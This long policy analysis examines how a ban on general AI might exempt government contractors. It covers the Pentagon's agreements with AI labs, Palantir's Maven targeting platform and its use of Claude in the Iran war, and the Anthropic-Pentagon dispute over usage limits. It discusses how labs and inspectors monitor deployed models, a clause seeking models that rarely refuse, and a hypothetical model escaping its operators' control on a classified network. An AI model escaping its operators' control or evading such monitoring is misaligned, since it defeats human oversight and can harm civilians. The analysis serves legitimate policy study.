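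These requests look absurd for departments of that size, yet Wendt kept writing letters for four years. Signing a letter takes a chief almost no effort, and officials at any of roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States could sign one. The ATF was not the customer, so it had no interest of its own in approving the sales. But an independent inspector is of limited use if it generally accepts what customers say they need.

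### Plutonium, guns and model weights

The two regimes differ most in who may build. Nuclear law names a few agencies and automatically exempts only some of their prime contractors, while gun law lets any licensed manufacturer build machine guns for any police force. SB 53's contract clause is closer to the gun rule. The EU's exclusion is looser still because no official has to sign anything, so a supplier can, in effect, certify itself.

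A ban on general AI could follow the stricter nuclear approach, with controls that don't depend on whether the product is plutonium or software. Only named agencies could order the training of a general model, and a separate regulator would have to approve each subcontractor. The regulator could also compare what an agency orders with what it could plausibly use, which would have caught Wendt early.

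Both older exemptions cover the dangerous item itself, so they resemble an AI exemption that covers the model and not just the system around it. This is less of a problem with physical goods. Each machine gun has a serial number and an entry in a federal registry, and inspectors can weigh plutonium, though imperfectly. Physical goods also leave the supplier on delivery, as triggers did when Rocky Flats shipped them to the government.

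A model's weights fit on a few storage drives, and a lab that delivers them to an agency still has them unless it deletes its own copy. Even if the contract gives the agency ownership, an inspector cannot easily prove that no other copy exists. The rule that a closing dealer must hand over his samples therefore has no reliable equivalent for weights. A false order would also be more serious for a general model, because the company could copy the model as often as it liked, while a dealer with a false law letter gets only the guns it lists.

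Skills are even harder to take back, though this problem is not unique to AI. Gun makers have long sold machine guns to armies and semi-automatic rifles based on similar designs to civilians. But former AI staff can use their skills elsewhere more easily than nuclear workers could. An engineer who has trained a general model for the Pentagon can join another company and rent chips, while a machinist who left Rocky Flats knew how to shape plutonium but could not buy any.

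The Atomic Energy Act also treats information about weapons design and the production of nuclear material as secret, even if a private person discovers it. Congress could try the same with methods for training general models. But many of those methods are also useful for training narrow models, so the secrecy would cover a good part of the industry that a tools-only law is meant to leave unrestricted.

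Advanced chips are probably the closest thing AI has to plutonium. Inspectors can count them, and a data center large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide. This is why Aguirre's proposal and MIRI's draft treaty both focus on computation. If a ban requires exempt training to happen in a few registered data centers, inspectors can check how much computing the contractor uses, much as they check the stock of nuclear material at a plant. These checks would help prevent unauthorized training, but they would do less to stop someone from running a copy of a finished model, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. And if exempt work produces more efficient training methods, a company that uses them outside the exemption can build a more capable model without exceeding the limit on computation.

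The nuclear record is most useful to anyone drafting an AI ban for what it shows about inspection. The Energy Department needed the triggers that Rockwell made, and it made very little effort to check how Rockwell made them. The Pentagon would be in a similar position with a lab whose model it depended on. An outside inspector with security clearances would help, as would keeping other laws in force at the contractor's sites so that investigators had another legal ground to enter. The inspector would also need enforceable rules and the power to impose fines before the first exempt training run, because a company could train and copy several generations of models in the eight years the Energy Department took to start fining its contractors.

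## What the Pentagon's agreements with four AI labs ask for

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The labs did not need an exemption because no law forbade the work. If a ban exempted government contracts, a lab would rely on a similar agreement, and its protection would depend on how precisely the agreement described the work.

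### The orders and the money

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the awards. CDAO (2025) asked for "agentic AI workflows", meaning AI that carries out tasks with many steps largely by itself, and described its approach as "commercial-first". *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon did not specify the missions but had previously expressed interest in AI for intelligence analysis, logistics and data collection.

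The formal notices are almost as vague. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for warfighting and "enterprise" (roughly, administrative) work. A prototype could be a new interface for an existing model, a fine-tuned version of it, or a general model trained from scratch. If an exemption allowed otherwise forbidden training when a contract orders it, a lab could argue that the notices' wording covers all three.

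The labs emphasised different parts of the work. OpenAI wrote of helping service members and their families get health care, making purchasing data easier to examine, and supporting cyber defense. It promised that every use would follow its usage policies. Anthropic planned working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data". xAI intended to build custom models for national security that could run in classified settings, according to Fortune (2025). It also offered staff with security clearances and engineers who would work alongside the customer, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*.

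The $200 million figure is a ceiling, and the recorded commitments are far lower. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a copy of the federal record for OpenAI's agreement, lists $1,999,999 in commitments by 31 March 2026, or 1% of the ceiling. The agreement began in June 2025, a month before the joint announcement. The Pentagon later extended it by a year, to June 2027, and the recorded value rose by one dollar. If a ban exempted government contractors, an extension like this could keep a lab exempt for another year at almost no cost to the government.

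HigherGov's records for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and Google (*HQ08832590013*) each list $1,999,998, but both date from August 2025. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* has the next number in the series and the same $200 million value, but it lists AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco as the recipient. This is probably the xAI award under another company's name, though the record does not mention xAI.

OpenAI also made a $3.5 million agreement with US Cyber Command in October 2025, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. This is more than the recorded commitment under OpenAI's $200 million agreement. The Cyber Command agreement is titled "AI platform training", which more likely means teaching staff to use a platform than training a model. Outsiders can find little more than a title like this for many military AI deals.

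### Advice from the labs and information from the Pentagon

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the news site obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages include the original agreements with all four labs and later amendments, many of them heavily redacted. The agreements called for prototypes that would improve "military advantage" or help with military decisions, in work ranging from combat to logistics. The Intercept reports that the prototypes became the basis of AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

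All four labs agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best language models, comment on its plans for adopting AI, and brief it on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. Their engineers and policy staff would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google would also run seminars on responsible AI and brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI.

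The labs were also to forecast the risks of their own next models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She thinks the labs' forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them and have emphasized risks that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race. The Pentagon does need to hear from the labs, because only they know certain things about their unreleased models. But under an exemption, a lab's forecast could lead an agency to order an otherwise forbidden model from that same lab.

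In return, the Pentagon could brief the labs on its missions, the threats it faced and its plans for AI. It could also share benchmark datasets, sets of test questions or tasks that measure how well a model does a particular job. Under the agreements, the briefings are meant to "inform development / release of technologies", with "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" expected in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

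Labs could easily use what they learn from this exchange in their civilian products. If a military benchmark shows that a lab's model loses track of long plans, the lab can fix that in its next commercial model without copying any files or reusing secret data.

The released pages record what each side promised. They do not show whether any lab has used military information this way, which briefings took place, or what the engineers did afterwards. A lab might keep its military work separate, and it could not lawfully put classified data into a public model.

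The amendments added items to the list of what the Pentagon was buying, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Readers cannot tell whether the Pentagon added a training course or a new model.

An amendment to OpenAI's agreement dated 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which may cover who inspects the work, but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google or xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, which may include one.

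### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

Labs train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a bomb. These refusals may hinder military users, since some of their ordinary work involves bombs. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause in the released papers in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The clause is in an expanded version of the prototype agreement, numbered P00003.

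OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the clause. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document was an earlier draft from the Pentagon, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had removed it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft.

Some evidence conflicts with this account. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed agreements, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A separate page, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

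OpenAI's explanation is still plausible. An agency can send the wrong file, and the signature page might refer to a later text with the same number. The lawyer may also have relied on the file's label without comparing versions. Publishing the signed P00003 would settle the matter.

OpenAI, though, says the Pentagon did ask for the clause. The request fits an AI strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026. Tillipman reports that Hegseth used the memo to tell the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts within 180 days, and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar rule. Its draft would bar AI systems from refusing a task because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

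A lab can make a model refuse less often by fine-tuning its weights or loosening the filters around it. Either way, the model can do roughly what it could before and is no more general, so a tools-only ban would treat the low-refusal version much like the original. But that version would be more dangerous if it leaked or were sold, because it would help criminals as readily as officers.

A version that refuses fewer requests could also be useful to a regulator, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. A test for something like the precursor traits in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has to measure a model's full abilities. An inspector who could test only the commercial version might underestimate what either version can do.

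### Military versions of commercial models

Most of the public evidence suggests that the labs adapt their commercial models for the Pentagon rather than train separate general models for it. CDAO chose a commercial-first approach, and Anthropic promised fine-tuned prototypes. In September 2026, Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was using commercial frontier models, some of them "military-tuned", on both classified and unclassified systems.

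The most widely available versions are on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported that the two additions were special versions for up to 3 million staff. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that OpenAI's product went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work.

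These products seem fairly ordinary. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* describes ChatGPT Mil as a day-to-day assistant. It and Grok for Government help with planning, logistics and administration, and both may handle sensitive but unclassified information, as Free Press Journal's *US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil* (2026) reported. One official complained to DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect the AI to an inbox. Those are limits of the system, and the model itself may be as good as the commercial one.

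Anthropic describes its Claude Gov models as "custom built" for national-security customers, and xAI promised custom models, which suggests something more ambitious. But "custom" could mean either a light fine-tune or a full training run. The recorded commitments make a full run less likely, since $2 million would cover only a tiny part of the cost of training a frontier model. The papers don't rule one out, though, because a lab could pay for the training itself in the hope of later sales, and the redacted items might include a new model.

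If the labs mainly adapt commercial models, the Pentagon has no separate supply of general models. A ban on commercial training would end its supply too, unless the exemption covered training as well as adaptation. If the exemption did cover training, the Pentagon might have to pay the full cost of a model that civilian customers now help to fund, and a lab would be training general AI only because the exemption allowed it. Today's agreements do not require that, but a small change in their wording would allow it.

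### Agreements for classified networks

During its dispute with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon made agreements with the company's competitors to put their models on classified networks. The released papers include contract text only for OpenAI's agreement, from late February 2026.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from the agreement, which lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to existing rules on weapons and surveillance. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced on 2 March that the two sides had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported at the time that they had agreed on the wording but not formally signed it. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. The published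 terms cover how the military uses the model and do not limit how capable a model OpenAI may train.

OpenAI relies heavily on its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring tools it runs around the model. It claims full discretion over the stack and says it will not supply "guardrails off" models. The model runs only in the cloud, so OpenAI can watch for forbidden uses and update its filters. The agreement allows all lawful purposes, and Tillipman points out that nobody outside can tell what happens if the stack blocks a lawful use.

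The cloud arrangement, which lets OpenAI keep running the model, is a sensible protection against misuse by the state, but it would work against a ban on general AI. To stop a company from benefiting from an exemption, a law would ideally make it hand over every copy of the model, so a drafter can't fully achieve both protections. One compromise would be to keep the weights in a registered data center where the lab maintains the filters and an independent inspector controls any copying. The lab and the Pentagon would both have to trust the inspector with the model.

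Google's classified agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", PYMNTS reported, citing The Information. According to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, the agreement also has language about Google's safety settings and filters "at the government's request", similar to that in the OpenAI and xAI deals. If OpenAI's agreement does contain a similar term, it would be hard to reconcile with the company's claim to full discretion.

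On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with a wider group. DW listed seven firms: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source AI. Oracle joined them, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. SpaceX had merged with xAI earlier that year (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and the supplier of Grok on GenAI.mil appears under a third name, Starshield AI. A law that exempted companies by name would therefore need regular updates.

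The firms' products will run on networks that store classified information, but SiliconANGLE could not establish which products the agreements covered. One firm said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that the Pentagon did not disclose the payments and that some firms had only an agreement, with a formal contract to follow. If an exemption depended on a contract, a firm that started training after a press release but before signing would be breaking the law, unless the law let a later contract cover earlier work.

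The public record gets thinner as the work becomes more secret.

| Agreement | Date | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes from the four labs | June and July 2025 | Redacted agreements and amendments |
| OpenAI's expanded prototype agreement, P00003 | February 2026 | A version that OpenAI and the Pentagon call a draft |
| OpenAI on classified networks | February 2026 | A redacted amendment, and extracts from OpenAI |
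| Google on classified networks | 2026 | Press reports of some terms; no text released by September |
| xAI on classified networks | 2026 | Press reports of some terms; no text released by September |
| The wider group on classified networks | May 2026 | The firms' names and the general purpose |

### Other transaction agreements and their inspectors

The four 2025 awards are all "other transaction" agreements, which federal law defines mainly as agreements that are not procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Congress authorized NASA to make them in 1958 and later authorized the Pentagon, partly to attract companies that would not accept the usual purchasing rules. For a prototype, the law generally requires that a company that does little traditional defense work play a significant role, or that the companies share the cost. If the prototype succeeds and the original award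 was competitive, the agency can give the same company a production deal without a new competition.

CDAO presented its awards as proof that military buying can keep up with new technology. An expert who spoke to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) called such agreements the perfect way to facilitate sweetheart deals. Both could be right, because the Pentagon saves time partly by skipping steps that would expose a bad deal.

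The records for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google list their awards as exempt from federal cost accounting standards, and each award is for a fixed amount. The Pentagon can therefore pay the agreed sum without learning what the work cost or how the lab divided its spending. If a lab trained one model for both military and commercial use, the payment records would not show how much of the training the Pentagon had funded.

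Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and claim money later under the Contract Disputes Act. Tillipman notes that the act does not apply to other transactions. A lab's right to refuse an order to train a larger model might therefore be strong or nonexistent, depending on what it had negotiated.

It is also unclear whether an exemption like California's, which depends on a "contract" with a federal body, would cover such agreements. A court would probably treat a binding other transaction as a contract in the ordinary sense, but the lab's opponents could point out that federal law puts it in a separate category. A drafter could exclude other transactions from an exemption in one sentence.

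Several bodies can look into the work, but none of them resembles the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has to approve many of the Energy Department's subcontractors. CDAO can check what it receives, but it is the customer. The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate, and committees of Congress can ask for documents. Federal law has generally given GAO, Congress's auditors, the right to examine a company's records when a prototype agreement provides for more than $5 million in payments. There has been an exception for some companies that have not recently accepted government audits. A $200 million ceiling should meet the threshold, though a lab might argue that a $2 million commitment does not.

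People who can read the agreement may still be unable to examine the model. The Brennan Center questions whether even the Pentagon can get enough data from proprietary AI systems to check them properly, and reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its testing of major weapons systems. The public can request documents, but The Intercept had to sue to get its 400 pages, and the oversight section was blacked out.

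Under its classified agreement, OpenAI uses filters and cleared staff to continuously monitor how the Pentagon uses the model. A ban with an exemption would also require somebody to monitor OpenAI. That monitor would need to see the training run, the finished weights and every place where the company kept a copy of them.

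## Palantir and the path from a commercial model to a classified system

Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for targeting, began in 2017 as a project to identify people and vehicles in drone video. Google was one of the suppliers. In 2018 several thousand of its employees signed a letter of protest, and the company announced that it would not renew its contract when it expired in 2019. Palantir took over much of the work. Google has since returned to military AI and now supplies models for classified networks.

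The original Maven would not have needed an exemption from a ban on general AI, because software that spots trucks in a video is a tool, not general AI. Such tools can still do harm, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Maven added general AI later, after Palantir began offering Anthropic's Claude to military and intelligence agencies in November 2024, but kept its name, main contractor and purpose. If Congress had exempted Maven by name in 2018, that exemption could have covered a general model several years later without another vote.

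### Palantir's contracts

In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of Project Maven, to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). The contract was initially worth up to $480 million, and the Pentagon added $795 million in 2025. This fits the $1.3 billion total in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

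The platform then spread quickly. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). By September more than 100,000 people were using it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief told Defense One that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026).

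Palantir's largest agreement is with the Army. On 31 July 2025, the Army merged 75 contracts for Palantir's products into a single enterprise agreement lasting up to 10 years (U.S. Army, 2025). The Army and other parts of the Pentagon may spend up to $10 billion under it but have not committed to a particular amount. Palantir was the only bidder, according to the award notice in *$10B Contract Transitions Palantir’s Existing Work Under Unified Army Agreement* (EnvZone, 2025). Two weeks later, the U.S. Marine Corps finalized a separate Maven licence covering all Marines. *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that Palantir's revenue from the US government was nearly $2 billion in 2025.

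The Army's merger of the 75 contracts would have changed Palantir's position under some exemptions. Only 15 were prime contracts, and the award notice shows that Palantir had been a subcontractor on some of the others. The nuclear rules exempt many prime contractors automatically, but not subcontractors. Under an AI law built the same way, Palantir would have needed a regulator's approval for its subcontracts in June 2025. By August, after the merger, it might have needed none, although its engineers were doing the same work.

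The enterprise agreement covers Palantir's commercial products, which can include other companies' models. An Army unit that orders Palantir's software may therefore get a general-purpose model from a lab that has no contract with the Army.

### From Anthropic's weights to an analyst's screen

Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in November 2024. Military and intelligence agencies would use Claude inside Palantir's AI Platform, which connects models to a customer's data. Claude would run through Amazon SageMaker in a Palantir environment that the Pentagon had accredited at Impact Level 6, which allows data classified up to secret. Few companies have that accreditation, which software suppliers need for this kind of work, as Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) explains. Anthropic could reach secret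 networks through Palantir's accredited environment.

In an arrangement like this, a request typically takes four steps:

1. An analyst types a question into Palantir's software.
2. The software adds instructions and relevant data, such as intelligence reports, and sends everything to the model as a prompt.
3. The model runs on the cloud host's machines and produces an answer.
4. Palantir's software shows the answer to the analyst or passes it to another program.

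Anthropic has no part in any of these steps. It trained the model and supplied a copy of it.

| Layer | Who can see the prompts | Who can change the model | Whose terms apply | What would need an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab (Anthropic) | Nobody at the lab, unless the customer gives it access | The lab can retrain the model and offer a new version | The lab's usage policy, through its deal with the integrator or host | Training the model and keeping the weights |
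| Cloud host (Amazon) | Cleared staff, if the access controls let them | The host can remove a copy but does not normally retrain it | The host's service terms | Holding the weights |
| Integrator (Palantir) | Cleared staff with access to the platform | The integrator can swap models and rewrite the instructions around them | The integrator's contract with the agency | Deploying the model |
| Agency (the Pentagon) | The users, and officials who control the records | Users can choose among the models on offer | The agency's own rules and the law | Buying and using the model, if the ban binds agencies |

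The lab decides what the model can do, but a new version has no effect on a classified network until someone installs it there. If Anthropic found a dangerous flaw in Claude, it could fix its commercial service the same day and still have to wait for Palantir and the Pentagon to replace the classified copy.

Palantir, by contrast, can replace the lab. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. The Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and people building applications on the platform chose among them. Sankar was advertising a feature that Palantir sells, so his claim of "no operational impact" deserves some suspicion. The change also took months. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using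 Claude in February, during the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over use limits, the model was too deeply built into military systems to remove quickly, according to *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Still, the Pentagon kept Maven and changed the model inside it, so a lab that reaches the military through an integrator has limited bargaining power once rival models are available.

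Sankar also listed Nvidia's Nemotron among the replacements. Nemotron is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights, and Nvidia cannot monitor how people use them or withdraw them. If an exemption allowed a company to train such a model for the Pentagon and publish the weights, the model would be available for civil use as soon as it was released, and no later inspection could undo that.

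### Which company the exemption would have to reach

Under a ban as broad as Sanders and Casar's, Anthropic, Amazon and Palantir would all need an exemption, but some would have a stronger claim to one than others. Palantir has long had contracts with the Pentagon. The Pentagon announced its first direct agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, eight months after Claude became available through Palantir. During those months, an exemption limited to companies with a federal contract would have been easy for Palantir to claim but hard for Anthropic, even though Anthropic was the one training general AI.

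Timing would also have been a problem for Anthropic, because it trained the Claude 3 models for ordinary customers before the partnership existed, so no government contract could have ordered the training. Under a ban, Palantir would have had no commercial model to use, so it and the Pentagon would have had good reason to ask for an exemption that let a subcontractor train one.

Palantir would also lose less than a lab under a tools-only law. In the 2024 announcement, Sankar described an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents, built with Claude and Palantir's platform, to cut part of its underwriting from two weeks to three hours. A ban on general AI would end that use of Claude. But Palantir could still sell the insurer its platform with narrow models, and Palantir's engineers could keep building agents on general models for the Pentagon. If Congress later lifted the ban, Palantir would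 have years of practice building these agents that a company serving only insurers would lack.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reports that US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, used Maven with Claude and other AI tools to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April.

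Maven combined radar signals, drone and satellite images, intercepted communications and other information into one picture of the battlefield. It identified which unit was best placed to hit a target and drew up options for the attack, including the munitions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described these functions at a Palantir conference in March (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

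Claude's contribution is harder to establish. Manson and Chang write that Claude and other tools helped generate "points of interest", while The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Olson, listed intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles as uses of Claude. Sankar denies that AI picks targets and says people run the targeting process.

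Sankar's own figures make that process look very fast, however. He said one person can now plan 1,000 strikes for a single day in four hours, which used to take 50 people two weeks. That is about 14 seconds per strike. Other people may study each target separately, so a target may get more attention than that. But the figures suggest that the line between a point of interest and a target depends on how much time the reviewers have. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed Project Maven, has warned that adding Claude could weaken human judgement.

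The government used at least one other commercial model besides Claude in the war. In June, while defending one of Elon Musk's data centers against a lawsuit, it acknowledged in court that it had used Musk's AI, Grok, to enable strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026). Military use of a model had become an argument for protecting the infrastructure behind it, a benefit to the company that no exemption mentions.

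### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to the television station KEYT.

Outdated intelligence is the best-documented cause. The school building had once been part of a military base but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed the information to Central Command. Early sources disagreed about what the planners believed was there. One told the Washington Post, in a report carried by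 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military had identified the building as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot nearby.

Years before the strike, an intelligence analyst noticed the change at the site and recorded it in a note, but the targeting staff missed the note because the systems involved did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.

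The sources disagree more sharply about AI. People who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed humans. Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared old and new satellite images. In September, however, officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was one of several preventable failures, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reported that month that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

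These accounts can all be true. A wrong label from the Defense Intelligence Agency would produce a wrong target even if the software worked properly, and staff who trusted the software too much would be less likely to question the label. Palantir's denial covers only whether the software failed, not whether the platform made checking too easy to skip, which is partly a matter of design. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so do not get them. If that is what happened here, Palantir and the Pentagon share the responsibility.

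The Pentagon could resolve much of this by publishing its findings. Central Command received the results of an independent investigation in April, KEYT reported, but the Pentagon had released nothing by 26 November. A Senate committee has voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon publishes the findings, according to Amnesty International USA.

### How far a supplier can see

In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether Claude had played a role in the Minab strike. "We don't have access to, we don't know exactly how these models were used," he said. He also maintained that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. The Next Web rightly objects that someone who doesn't know how the military used the model cannot know whether it followed that principle. Amodei could reasonably say he had no sign of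 a violation, but he was relying on the Pentagon's procedures and had no way to check them.

He may have known more than he could say, since Anthropic was suing the government and the details were classified. But one would expect a lab to lack access when its model runs inside Palantir's environment. Members of Congress were not much better informed. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS in *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that he didn't have enough detail to know whether a person always approved strikes.

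This matters for laws that rely on developers to report problems. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, starting when they discover it. If a model on a classified network escaped its operators' control and somebody died, but only Palantir and the Pentagon could see the records, the lab might never discover the incident and the deadline would never start running. This could happen even if the law had no exemption for federal contracts.

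A lab can see more of how the military uses its model. At OpenAI, for example, cleared staff monitor the Pentagon's use of the company's classified model. But a lab that reads military prompts can also learn from them, so lawmakers who rely on the lab to catch misuse would find it harder to limit what it gains from exempt work.

They could instead require the integrator to keep complete records and let an independent inspector read them. The inspector would have to start with Palantir, because the lab would have the training records and the original weights, but no records of what the model did in Iran.

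## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its last two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon cut the company out of its supply chain. Both sides assumed that Anthropic could lawfully train general models. They disagreed about who decides what a general model may do once the state has it. Under a ban, an exempt supplier could have the same disagreement with its customer.

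### Two limits and a deadline

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California traces the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The terms allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the limits. The Pentagon did not treat them as a security problem at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the July 2025 agreement.

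That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department, its contractors and its subcontractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. In his January memo, Hegseth then made the same demand of all the department's AI suppliers.

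Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable". He also gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to supply goods and services for national defense. Anyone drafting an exemption that depends on a government contract would therefore have to settle whether an order imposed on an unwilling lab under the Act counts as a contract.

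Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. A letter dated 3 March formally applied the label. On 4 March, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

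### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's argument starts from accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and courts can enforce them, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's executives. On this view, a supplier that forbids a lawful use is substituting its own judgement for the public's. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon could also say that, because it wanted "all lawful uses" rather than "all uses", it was asking only for what the law already allowed.

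Commanders also have a practical need to know before an operation that a system will work as instructed. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but a general would understandably want to know this before a raid began.

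Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, defended the Pentagon after it lost in Lin's court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

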